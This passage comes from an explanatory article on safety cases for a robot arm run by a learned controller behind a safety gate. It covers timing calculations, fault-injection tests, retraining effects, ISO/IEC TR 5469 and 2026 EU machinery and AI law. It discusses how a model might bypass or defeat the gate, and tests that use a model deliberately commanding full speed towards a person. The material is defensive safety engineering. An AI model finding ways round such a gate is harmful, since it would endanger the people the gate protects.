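| The fallback stops the arm safely | Braking tests with the heaviest load in the worst positions | Repeat if the new model can reach new positions or carry heavier objects |
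| The assumptions remain true | Logs of stops, braking distances and curtain alignment | Compare the gate's interventions before and after |

The hazard analysis changes the design before anyone tests it. Nothing commands the arm to stop if a person reaches around the end of the curtain, so the curtain needs side panels. The arm may resume too soon if a child has climbed through to its side, where no beam detects them, so a person has to look at the table and press a reset button outside the curtain. Broken glass would fly through the beams whatever the gate did, so the arm is allowed to clear only plastic cups. The main claim includes this restriction, and somebody has to enforce it.

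The timing claim must specify the maximum delay between the beam breaking and the arm starting to brake. Suppose the hand moves at 1 metre a second, and the arm starts to brake after 0.1 seconds, at 2.5 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the gripper is moving towards the hand and covers 2.5 centimetres before it brakes and 1.25 while it brakes. The hand covers 20 centimetres in the same time, so the original gap of 30 centimetres shrinks to 6.25. A delay of 0.15 seconds would close the gap completely, so the tests have to confirm that the delay stays below that limit.

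A hand moving at 1.5 metres a second would narrow the gap by 33.75 centimetres, however well the gate worked. The assumed hand speed should therefore be checked at least as carefully as the gate's program, because no proof about the program will show that the assumed speed is wrong.

### Breaking the arm on purpose

The most convincing evidence for the bypass, timing and fallback claims comes from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and check the response. They can replace the learned model with a program that outputs random commands, and then with one that always requests full speed towards the person. The gate must keep the robot within its safety limits in both tests, because the safety argument does not rely on the model behaving well.

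Other tests attack the gate itself. Engineers freeze its processor, unplug its network cable, and delay its messages by 200 milliseconds. Each time, the arm has to stop within the time the design allows for that fault. They also hold one of the two motor relays closed, to imitate a welded contact, and check that the arm still stops and won't restart. To test for a less obvious bypass, they send a message that doubles a joint's gain. Negri sets similar criteria for the warehouse robot, which has to slow to 0.5 metres a second within 2 seconds of every injected sensor fault or unfamiliar input, for example.

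Random simulation can find combinations that nobody thought to inject. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated several spacecraft inspecting an object together behind gates that enforced limits on their motion. They found no scenario in which one central gate failed to keep all the spacecraft safe, but when each spacecraft had its own gate, the gates failed in some scenarios. Two robot arms that share a table could have the same problem, even if each arm has passed every test alone.

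Finding no failures in simulation is limited evidence. Three thousand random runs without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below one in a thousand, but only if the simulator resembles the real table.

### What survives retraining

Retraining the arm's model leaves the proof of the gate's logic valid. The other claims depend on how the new model runs and uses the arm. A larger network on a shared computer may delay the gate. A model that has learned to stack cups may carry five at once, so the arm takes longer to stop. Zheng and colleagues recommend giving each interface specification a version number and updating it whenever the model, its training data or its place of use changes. An engineer can then look up which evidence belongs to which version.

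If the demand-rate calculation in a safety case gives $5 \times 10^{-9}$ injuries an hour because the model errs only once in ten years, retraining the model invalidates that figure. Nobody can confirm the new model's error rate without waiting decades, and if it errs hourly, the hardware figure rises twentyfold. Assuming hourly errors from the start gives a higher figure, $10^{-7}$, but it remains valid after any update that leaves the gate's sensors, hardware and job unchanged.

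The same approach works for shared causes. The table counts them per dangerous command, so the result depends on the model. Engineers can instead estimate how many times an hour the gate becomes ineffective for any reason, and assume that the model errs every time. This estimate is more pessimistic, but a new model can then make the result worse only by creating new ways to defeat the gate. The log of interventions helps to detect that. If the gate stopped the old model twice a week and stops the new one forty times a week, the arm's behaviour has changed, even if nobody has been hurt.

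### Standards for the model and the gate

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three cases: AI is part of a safety function, a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to design a safety function. The arm with the light curtain is the second case. If its designers replaced the curtain with a learned hand detector, the gate would fall under the first.

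TR 5469 also assigns usage levels according to how much the AI can influence a safety function. These range from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that is so well separated from it that it has no influence. A learned controller behind a gate is usually in between, because its errors determine how often the gate has to act.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The requirements are to come in TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists the same three cases. According to the entry, the document is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples. It is listed as a committee draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.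 In March, Negri expected the specification to appear this year.

### What changed in European law in 2026

Two European laws apply to a robot like this. The Machinery Regulation, which covers the safety of the whole machine, applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component of certain products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended both.

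Under the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. However, the Machinery Regulation may apply for up to 18 months without the new requirements. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other products also start on 2 August 2028, while its duties for high-risk uses such as biometrics start on 2 December 2027.

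The amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component, where the difference between model and gate matters most. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for automation or convenience, in ways unrelated to safety, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

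A gate that uses AI to protect people is a safety component, and an outside body may need to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The requirement does not cover a light curtain, which does not use machine learning, but it is debatable whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving.

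The learned controller is harder to classify. Its purpose is automation, but without a gate its failure could injure someone. The definition does not specify whether to judge that failure with or without the gate working. A manufacturer could argue that the gate makes the controller's failures harmless, so only the gate is a safety component. To make that argument credible, the manufacturer would need evidence for all six claims in the table, including the one about bypasses.
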